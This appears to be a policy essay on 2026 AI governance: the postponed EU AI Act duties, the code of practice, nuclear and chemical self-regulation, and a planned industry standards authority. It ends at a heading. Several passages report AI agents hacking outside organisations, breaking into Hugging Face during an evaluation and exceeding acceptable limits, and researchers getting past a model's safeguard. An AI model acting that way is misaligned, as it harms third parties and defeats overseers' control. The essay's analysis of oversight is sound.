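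The AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for the products. Less than a month before the first date, the EU adopted an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. According to the recitals, which give the law's reasons, the delay was due to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and keeping the original timetable would have raised companies' costs too much.

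The duties come from the act, and a company can meet them without a standard, so the late standards didn't make a postponement legally unavoidable. The Commission could have written its own "common specifications" as a substitute, but the recitals list those as late too. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late, missing a deadline of 2 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

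When she proposed the delay, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it was "not about backing down from the rules". TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions lobbying by large technology companies and objections from Washington. The missing standards were a real problem, but they also gave people who wanted the delay anyway a respectable reason to support it.

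Industry experts help to draft the standards, so if late standards postpone the law, a company that dislikes the law benefits when the committee is slow. This doesn't show that anyone stalled, but the EU could remove this incentive by applying the duties on a fixed date, whether or not the standards are ready.

The new dates also encourage companies to release systems early. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before its deadline can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 would therefore have an advantage over one that goes on sale in January 2028, and the earlier tool's maker would have a reason to avoid major improvements.

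Even the new deadline of December 2027 is tight for some standards. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard at the end of May 2027, and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did for the first standard, companies will have about three months left to adopt it.

### Seven weeks in the lead

The first standard took about 177 weeks from request to citation, far longer than any model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and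 June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

The period between the Commission's request and the citation was about 25 times as long as that lead. The final review alone, from July to October 2026, lasted nearly twice as long as the lead.

The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because one model can overtake another by a small margin without making a safety test useless. A better measure would be how long a test remains informative. Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests that this period is often short too.

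A company that expects to lead for seven weeks may see an extra month of testing as giving up more than half of its lead. A common rule would ease this pressure on developers by imposing the same month on their rivals, but only if it is in force when the companies make their decisions.

### Why a management standard lasts longer

Slow procedures do less harm if the finished standard stays useful for years. ISO/IEC 42001, which the SC 42 committee published in 2023, is designed to last. It covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, makes named people responsible, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the company does this.

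None of these steps depends on a particular model, test or score. A company could follow the same cycle for a spam filter or a model that runs a laboratory, so new capabilities change the content of the risk assessment but not the requirement to do one. A standard that names a test is more likely to become outdated. If JTC 21 had written a set of biology questions and a pass mark into a standard in 2023, the Commission might have cited that standard in 2026, when every leading model gave the same result and the test no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones.

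The AI Act itself has such a threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, the threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of what a model can do. The legislators foresaw this and gave the Commission the power to change the threshold without a new law.

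The weakness of a management standard is that it doesn't measure the model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has and follows a procedure for judging risk, but not that its judgements are right. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could in principle all hold the certificate, even though they had very different rules for cyber capability.

A management standard makes it harder for competing developers to skip a step secretly, because the auditor will look for the record. But it largely leaves each company to define adequate testing, so a company that wants to rush can write itself a shorter procedure and follow that.

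The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for a different reason. European committees prefer to adopt international standards, but the Commission considered that this one's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the act requires. It therefore asked for a new standard, which became the one it cited in October 2026. The new standard is also a process standard, but this is thin evidence that committees agree on processes faster than on measurements. Logging and risk management are largely matters of process too, and those standards are still drafts.

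A standard could combine the two approaches by fixing the process and referring to a separate list of tests that a technical body updates every few months. This would keep the measurements current, but whoever controlled the list would have much of the power.

### A faster route for frontier models

The late standards concern high-risk systems. When a company builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, that company usually has to comply. Frontier models come under a separate chapter of the act, on general-purpose AI. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for that chapter and was relying instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

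Thirteen independent experts wrote the code for the Commission's AI Office, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. They began in autumn 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline. The fast route was also late, but it took less than a year.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most advanced models. A company that signs that chapter agrees to write a safety framework, identify the severe risks its model could create, test for them, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If the risk exceeds that level, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The company also agrees to send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, to use outside evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents.

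The safety chapter calls for up-to-date methods rather than naming particular tests, so it should stay current. But it has much the same weakness as a management standard, because each company proposes its own acceptable level of risk and justifies it to the AI Office. Anthropic had already signed the code when it withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026. The code didn't prevent the withdrawal, but it gives a regulator a reason to ask what level of risk Anthropic accepts under its new policy.

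Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which Soares lists under the name of its social network, X, signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

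A company that signs the code can cite it to show how it complies, but the authorities have to presume compliance only when a company follows a harmonised standard. The 2026 amending law describes the legal effect of such codes as limited, and it removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act.

### What refusing to sign has cost

Meta and xAI can refuse the voluntary code, but the act binds them as long as they sell in Europe. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must also address, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

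These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

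The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission chose these companies because of those omissions, not because they refused to sign the code. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with the substance of its three chapters in another way.

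The best-known inquiry so far concerns two companies that did sign. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission was still questioning both companies in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it is unclear whether it covers models that escape from a test. If the exemption applies, the law may not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

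Refusing to sign has therefore had no obvious consequences. It had almost none in the first year, when the Commission couldn't fine anybody, and the public record of the first four months of enforcement shows no penalty for it. The Commission hasn't named the advanced developers it wrote to, so Meta may have received harder questions than the signatories did. Any savings from signing would also be hard for outsiders to see, since they would come mostly from avoided legal work.

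Whether the law deters rushing depends partly on the size of the fine. The maximum, 3% of annual turnover, is about eleven days' sales. For Anthropic, that would be $1.4 billion at its May 2026 revenue of $47 billion a year. If a company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost would be about one day's sales, and releasing a model several weeks before a rival could easily be worth more. The Commission's power to restrict access to the market is a much bigger threat. If it kept a developer's models off the European market for a year, a developer that made a fifth of its sales there would lose revenue worth almost seven times the maximum fine.

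A threat of that size works only if companies believe the Commission would carry it out. Soares reported that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. In a letter, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She has a point, because developers will estimate their chance of a penalty from how the Commission treats the first offenders.

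### Two views of slowness

Critics of the delay can point out that developers have had no common rule for years. A careful company may spend money on safeguards that the eventual standard won't recognise. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties, so a careless company can wait without legal risk.

Defenders of a slow process argue that it gives more people a say. The European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A small group of developers could have finished sooner but might have written requirements that suited its own members. National votes also make companies across Europe more likely to accept the result.

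But JTC 21 may be less inclusive than this suggests. Questions to the Commission about how transparent CEN and CENELEC are and how varied the committee's experts are were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Taking part for several years requires time and travel, which a large company can manage more easily than a charity. When the standards bodies skip a formal vote to save time, they also lose some of the consensus that was supposed to justify the wait.

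Patience is easier to justify where the methods are immature. Because of the presumption of conformity, a bad harmonised standard can be worse than none. If a standard specified a weak test, a developer could pass the test, release a dangerous model and leave the authorities to prove that the model broke the law. Competitors would have little reason to do more than the test required. No agreed test yet shows that a frontier model is safe, so the Commission has good reason not to give any test legal force.

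That argument does little to excuse the standards that are late. Engineers have been logging software activity for decades, yet the logging draft reached its enquiry more than 15 months behind schedule. The case for waiting is stronger for frontier models, and a code that experts can rewrite in under a year is a reasonable substitute while the science develops. But if the Commission requested a harmonised standard in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for quality management, the Official Journal would not cite it until the middle of 2030.

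## Earlier industries: nuclear operators and chemical makers

An industry can write its own rules without waiting for an official committee. American nuclear operators and chemical makers each set up their own scheme after a disaster damaged the reputation of every company in the business. Nuclear plants became much safer by most measures, but chemical companies that joined their industry's scheme cut pollution no faster than those that stayed out.

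### Inspectors from the plant next door

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, on top of government requirements. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory organisation, meaning one that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members. As of INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every operator of a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member continuously.

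INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the process in 2011, when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies. About a third of a 20-person team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write and review their report. Among other things, they watch the operators in simulator exercises. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its objectives often exceed the legal requirements.

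INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. In 2011 about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which a former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

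The grades are otherwise largely confidential, and members may not use INPO's information for commercial advantage. This probably makes it easier for a plant to admit its problems. It also means the public has to trust an organisation whose directors run the companies it inspects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

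### Insurance and the regulator

A bad grade can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage at its members' plants, sees INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. If a utility left INPO, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing its cover, according to the oil spill commission. INPO can suspend an uncooperative member, which would make insurance harder to get, but as of 2007 it had never needed to.

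Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to care about each other's plants. The mutual insurer can charge its members extra premiums retrospectively, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, a blog post hostile to the government regulator, Devanney argues that federal nuclear liability law had already made the utilities each other's insurers, and that Three Mile Island made them realize this.

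That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can order a plant to shut down, and INPO tells it about serious problems at specific plants. The two worked together against Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections but wasn't satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to restart it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

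*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known account of INPO. Rees found INPO's success surprising and called its approach communitarian regulation. He wrote that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident, but that afterwards the utilities understood that one badly run plant could ruin them all. Rees didn't think community spirit was enough, though, and in later work he called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

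### How much credit INPO deserves

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents were about a seventh of their 1980s levels. These are INPO's own figures, though the oil spill commission reported similar gains.

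It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined at once, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. The regulator also changed its approach, and the operators gained experience with their reactors. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, divides the credit between the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a shift towards risk-based regulation.

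The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. A hundred reactors running for 28 years provide 2,800 reactor-years. If the risk of a meltdown were one in 3,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that period would be about 39 per cent. If the risk were ten times lower, the chance would be 91 per cent. A clean record is therefore quite likely at either risk level, which is why INPO relies on more frequent events, such as automatic shutdowns.

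INPO has also had failures. In 2002, after more than 20 years of inspections, it had to warn the industry about serious degradation of the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, which it attributed partly to a poor safety culture. The regulator, the NRC, can't be relied on to catch everything INPO misses either. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) argued that many NRC employees didn't trust its management, which discourages people from raising safety concerns.

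INPO's job was also easier because much of what it asked for was profitable. A plant that goes from 63 to 91 per cent of capacity has 44 per cent more electricity to sell, and a reactor that doesn't shut down unexpectedly is both safer and more profitable. INPO's record is therefore better evidence that an industry body can spread good practice than that it can make companies give up money.

### Responsible Care

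In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which American companies adopted in October 1989. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

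The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it never expelled one for failing to comply in the programme's first decade.

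King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database of factories' emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

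Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, which makes sense because they had more reputation to lose. But companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join. They could learn the most from the programme, and could also use it to deflect criticism.

Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

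They were cautious about saying that membership made companies worse. When they compared each company only with itself at other times, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left during the study, so this test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The data show no visible improvement in emissions from joining.

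### Later studies and outside certification

A company that pollutes heavily and expects trouble may be more likely to join the programme, so its later record is weak evidence of what joining did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would undo about four years of progress.

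Part of their method relied on conditions at a company's other plants. Local pressure on Dow Chemical in New Jersey, for example, might lead the whole company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant. This approach fails if the company responds by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, because the extra pollution there would look like an effect of membership. The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and method. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average change in pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis, and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee in a few. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme had reduced pollution on average.

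An accident had prompted the programme, so its effect on safety matters as well as its effect on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Later researchers count their work among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. The programme may therefore have done more to improve factory safety than to reduce air pollution, perhaps because a company bears more of the cost of its accidents than of its pollution.

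The association began to tighten the programme in 2002. It replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification. A federal report gave King and Lenox's research some of the credit for improving the programme, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

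Certification seems to have helped only a little. In preliminary results, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions fell compared with those of other plants after 2005. But members still polluted more, and their emissions didn't start to decline any faster. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members and non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare enough that they could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a certified management system, including one that meets ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't guarantee good results.

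### Why shared reputation wasn't enough

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so that can't explain why their results differed. The schemes themselves were very different.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 26 utilities with 66 sites in 2011 | About 160 companies in 1996 |
| **Who checks** | Visiting teams, about every two years | Each company assesses itself |
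| **What they check** | Performance against common objectives | Progress on practices, with targets the company sets |
| **If a company does badly** | Poor grade in front of its peers, higher premiums, possible report to the regulator | Private pressure and offers of help |
| **Lobbying** | INPO does none | The same association lobbies for the industry |

The number of members affects both the incentive to behave well and the cost of checking. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on safety to save its industry $100 million in expected damage to its reputation, split equally among members. The company's share of the benefit is $3.8 million with 26 members and about $0.6 million with 160. Neither justifies the expense. If better grades also save the company $7 million in premiums, the spending pays for itself in the smaller group but not in the larger one. An unusually big company might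 spend the money anyway, which fits King and Lenox's finding that large companies were keener to join.

INPO can visit all 66 nuclear sites every two years with 33 inspections a year. Responsible Care members had at least 700 facilities in a typical year of King and Lenox's sample, so the same schedule would have required at least 350 inspections a year. INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, and it matches industry salaries so that its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect.

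Pollution hurt chemical makers mainly through public opinion, as King and Lenox point out, and their association could also try to change that opinion, which was easier than reducing the pollution. The Cato Institute's *Green firms bearing gifts* describes the association's environmental efforts as a way to discourage costly new regulation, although it says that such efforts involve real improvements. The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably, citing research showing that executives from leading companies pressed laggards to comply, but the emissions data suggest that this pressure wasn't strong enough.

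King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can see what companies are doing and impose penalties. Both cases fit this conclusion, but they can't show which feature matters most, because INPO had inspections, insurance, few members and a strong regulator, while Responsible Care began with none of these.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers resemble the nuclear utilities in some ways. There are only a handful of them, they can easily pay for expert inspectors, and a catastrophe at one could bring strict regulation for all. But a developer has less to lose from a rival's accident than a utility did. A utility's customers usually couldn't switch suppliers after an accident, so other utilities gained nothing from it. AI customers can switch within minutes, as some did when they left ChatGPT for Claude after the Pentagon dispute. A developer may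 therefore profit from a rival's disgrace if the public blames the company and not the technology.

Direct competition also makes it harder to borrow inspectors from other companies. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a good deal about its next model. In 2011, the official in charge of offshore regulation raised a similar concern, warning that oil companies might not want to reveal proprietary technology to each other. A body with only permanent staff could avoid some of this problem, but would lack the current expertise and personal ties that visiting peers bring to INPO.

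Competitors can regulate themselves. American stockbrokers compete under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and nuclear utilities kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors. Sharing may be harder for frontier AI developers. The utilities all sold the same product, electricity, but a developer's safety methods may be hard to separate from the research that makes its model better than the others.

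The technology is a bigger difference. INPO's inspectors visit fixed sites with a few well-understood designs, and they can compare a reactor with decades of data from similar ones. A new AI model may have abilities that earlier models lacked. If the lead in AI keeps changing hands about every seven weeks, it would change about 15 times between two INPO-style inspections, and a single inspection would last for most of a typical lead. Inspectors would have to be there constantly, or inspect the company's methods more than its models. INPO may soon face a milder version of this problem, since it is preparing to help newcomers build and run plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

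Company safety frameworks, which developers write and largely assess themselves, look more like early Responsible Care. Outside auditors would improve them, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that the improvement could be small if auditors only check that a company follows its own procedure. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could ask for more than compliance with a company's own procedure.

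An AI counterpart to INPO would still lack the backing that made INPO's warnings hard to ignore. American AI developers don't need an operating licence that a regulator could suspend, and they don't depend on a mutual insurer for cover. Even with a regulator and an insurer behind it, INPO was slow. More than three years passed between its first reports about Peach Bottom and the executives' departure, and a frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

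## An industry-run standards authority: the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning began as a proposal for a body overseen by the US government. The companies now intend to start without the government. Rivals would be free to ignore the authority's rules, and the companies have not announced any penalty for members that break them.

### The June shutdown

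In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that less capable models from its rivals could do the same things, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It then negotiated for about two weeks to bring them back, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI wanted to avoid similar restrictions, so it launched its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

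Losing two weeks of its lead is a heavy penalty for a company that can expect to lead the field for about seven. But a penalty makes developers more careful only if they know in advance what will trigger it, and Anthropic could not have learned that from any published rule. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to want written rules, whatever they thought about safety.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published on 14 July, proposed an American standards body that the industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

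Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that in April he had proposed something similar to Hassabis's plan, and that Google had adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June. But the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all endorsed Hassabis's version within about a day, and Hassabis wanted the body to be running by the end of the year.

### One model's path through the Hassabis design

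When a developer has trained a model and wants to sell it, the standards body's rules first determine whether the model is "frontier-class", based on its scores on a set of benchmarks. Hassabis doesn't say who runs these benchmarks, but presumably the developer does, since nobody outside the company has seen the model. If the model qualifies, the developer becomes a "frontier lab", and the body encourages it to publish technical details, keep its internal security strong, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

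The developer would give the body access to the model up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the June presidential order. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test the model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields. It might also look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. At first the body would consult developers when writing these tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

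In this first phase, Hassabis names no consequence for a model that does badly. The developer could fix the problem, delay the release or ignore the result. Once the testing has proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If someone found a serious vulnerability after release, the developer would work with the body to fix it.

In the voluntary phase, a careful developer can lose its lead by submitting its model for testing. Suppose company A finishes its model ten days before company B. If A submits its model for 30 days and B doesn't, B releases 20 days ahead of A. The compulsory phase removes this disincentive because testing delays both companies by 30 days, so A still releases ten days ahead.

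Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would carry prestige, which could attract developers while the tests are voluntary. The prestige may appeal to a newcomer that wants attention, but OpenAI hardly needs it. Once the tests become compulsory, a developer whose model is just above the threshold would have a reason to keep its benchmark scores down.

The design would keep up with the technology much better than Europe's standards do. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter. The EU took 177 weeks to get its first AI standard from request to citation, long enough for 13 quarterly updates.

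But a test before release would miss some of the worst incidents of 2026, because they happened during development. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Thomas would have inspectors audit developers from the time they select training data, and would require safety tests even for models that only the developer's own staff use. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, also proposes guaranteeing evaluators access to internal systems. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

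### How the government dropped out

For a few weeks, the administration seemed to be heading the same way. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. President Trump's chief of staff was reviewing it.

By September the partnership had stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese-language account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both explanations could be right, since this opposition may be why the order lacked support. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before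 the government got involved. If that consensus has to include Meta, Zuckerberg has something close to a veto.

The administration had also wavered over milder oversight. Lawfare reports that the administration called off the signing of its voluntary-review order about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. It released a version of the order on 2 June.

The three companies had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed three days later that they were working together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that they would go ahead without government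 oversight and hoped to launch the body in late 2026 or early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

In early December the Authority still appeared to be only a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no better source has confirmed it. On 3 December, administration officials met companies that had signed a separate White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* doesn't mention the Authority. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies' leaders repeated their calls for stricter rules on 30 November.

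The companies seem to want leaders whom both political parties would accept. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists two people they considered for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. While in government, Krishnan said there would be no "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. The companies had reportedly not yet formally approached everyone on their lists.

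The table compares Hassabis's proposal with what the press has reported about the Authority.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The companies' plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| **Government oversight** | Yes | None, though some company representatives hope for it later |
| **Who tests models** | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside organisations, and possibly the Authority itself |
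| **Which models** | Those that reach the body's benchmarks | Those that reach the Authority's benchmarks, but membership rules are undecided |
| **Outside auditors** | The body encourages them | The Authority sets their qualifications |
| **Incidents** | Developers work with the body on vulnerabilities after release | The Authority sets rules for reporting safety and security incidents |
| **Companies' own pledges** | No role for the body | The Authority defines how they should work in practice |
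| **A model that fails** | Later, no access to the US market | Unknown |

The rules on reporting incidents could be the most useful addition. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. A company that reports honestly while its rivals keep quiet will look like the most dangerous. A common rule would remove that disadvantage, at least among the members.

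Qualifications for auditors would stop a developer from hiring an unqualified one, but may come too late. The companies at the December meeting agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, possibly before the Authority exists.

### The stockbrokers' regulator

FINRA's rules work because brokers can't easily avoid them. An American firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to be a member. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks its rules, and expulsion normally ends the firm's business with the public. The SEC supervises FINRA and can add or remove rules. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to Thomas, FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

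As reported, the Authority would start with voluntary membership and no supervisor. A member expelled for breaking the rules would no longer have to follow them, and expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. Expulsion might also hurt the Authority. If the three founders shared its costs equally, expelling one would take away a third of its income. Thomas would avoid this dependence on individual developers through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers.

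Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which companies paid the agencies that rated their securities. They want developers to pay for shared testing equipment, and money from outside the industry to fund the writing of standards. They are less confident than Thomas that a majority of public governors is enough, because those governors' interests can change.

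FINRA is an imperfect model in other ways. Unlike an inspection of a stockbroker, a test of a frontier model could reveal information that is itself a national security secret. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Thomas doubts that the SEC has the technical expertise or security clearances to supervise this work, so he would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

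Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers who sign off evaluations inside each company. This would give them some of the protection that structural engineers have, but only if developers had to belong to the scheme. Otherwise, a developer could leave and release its model without the officer's signature.

### An agency like the aviation regulator

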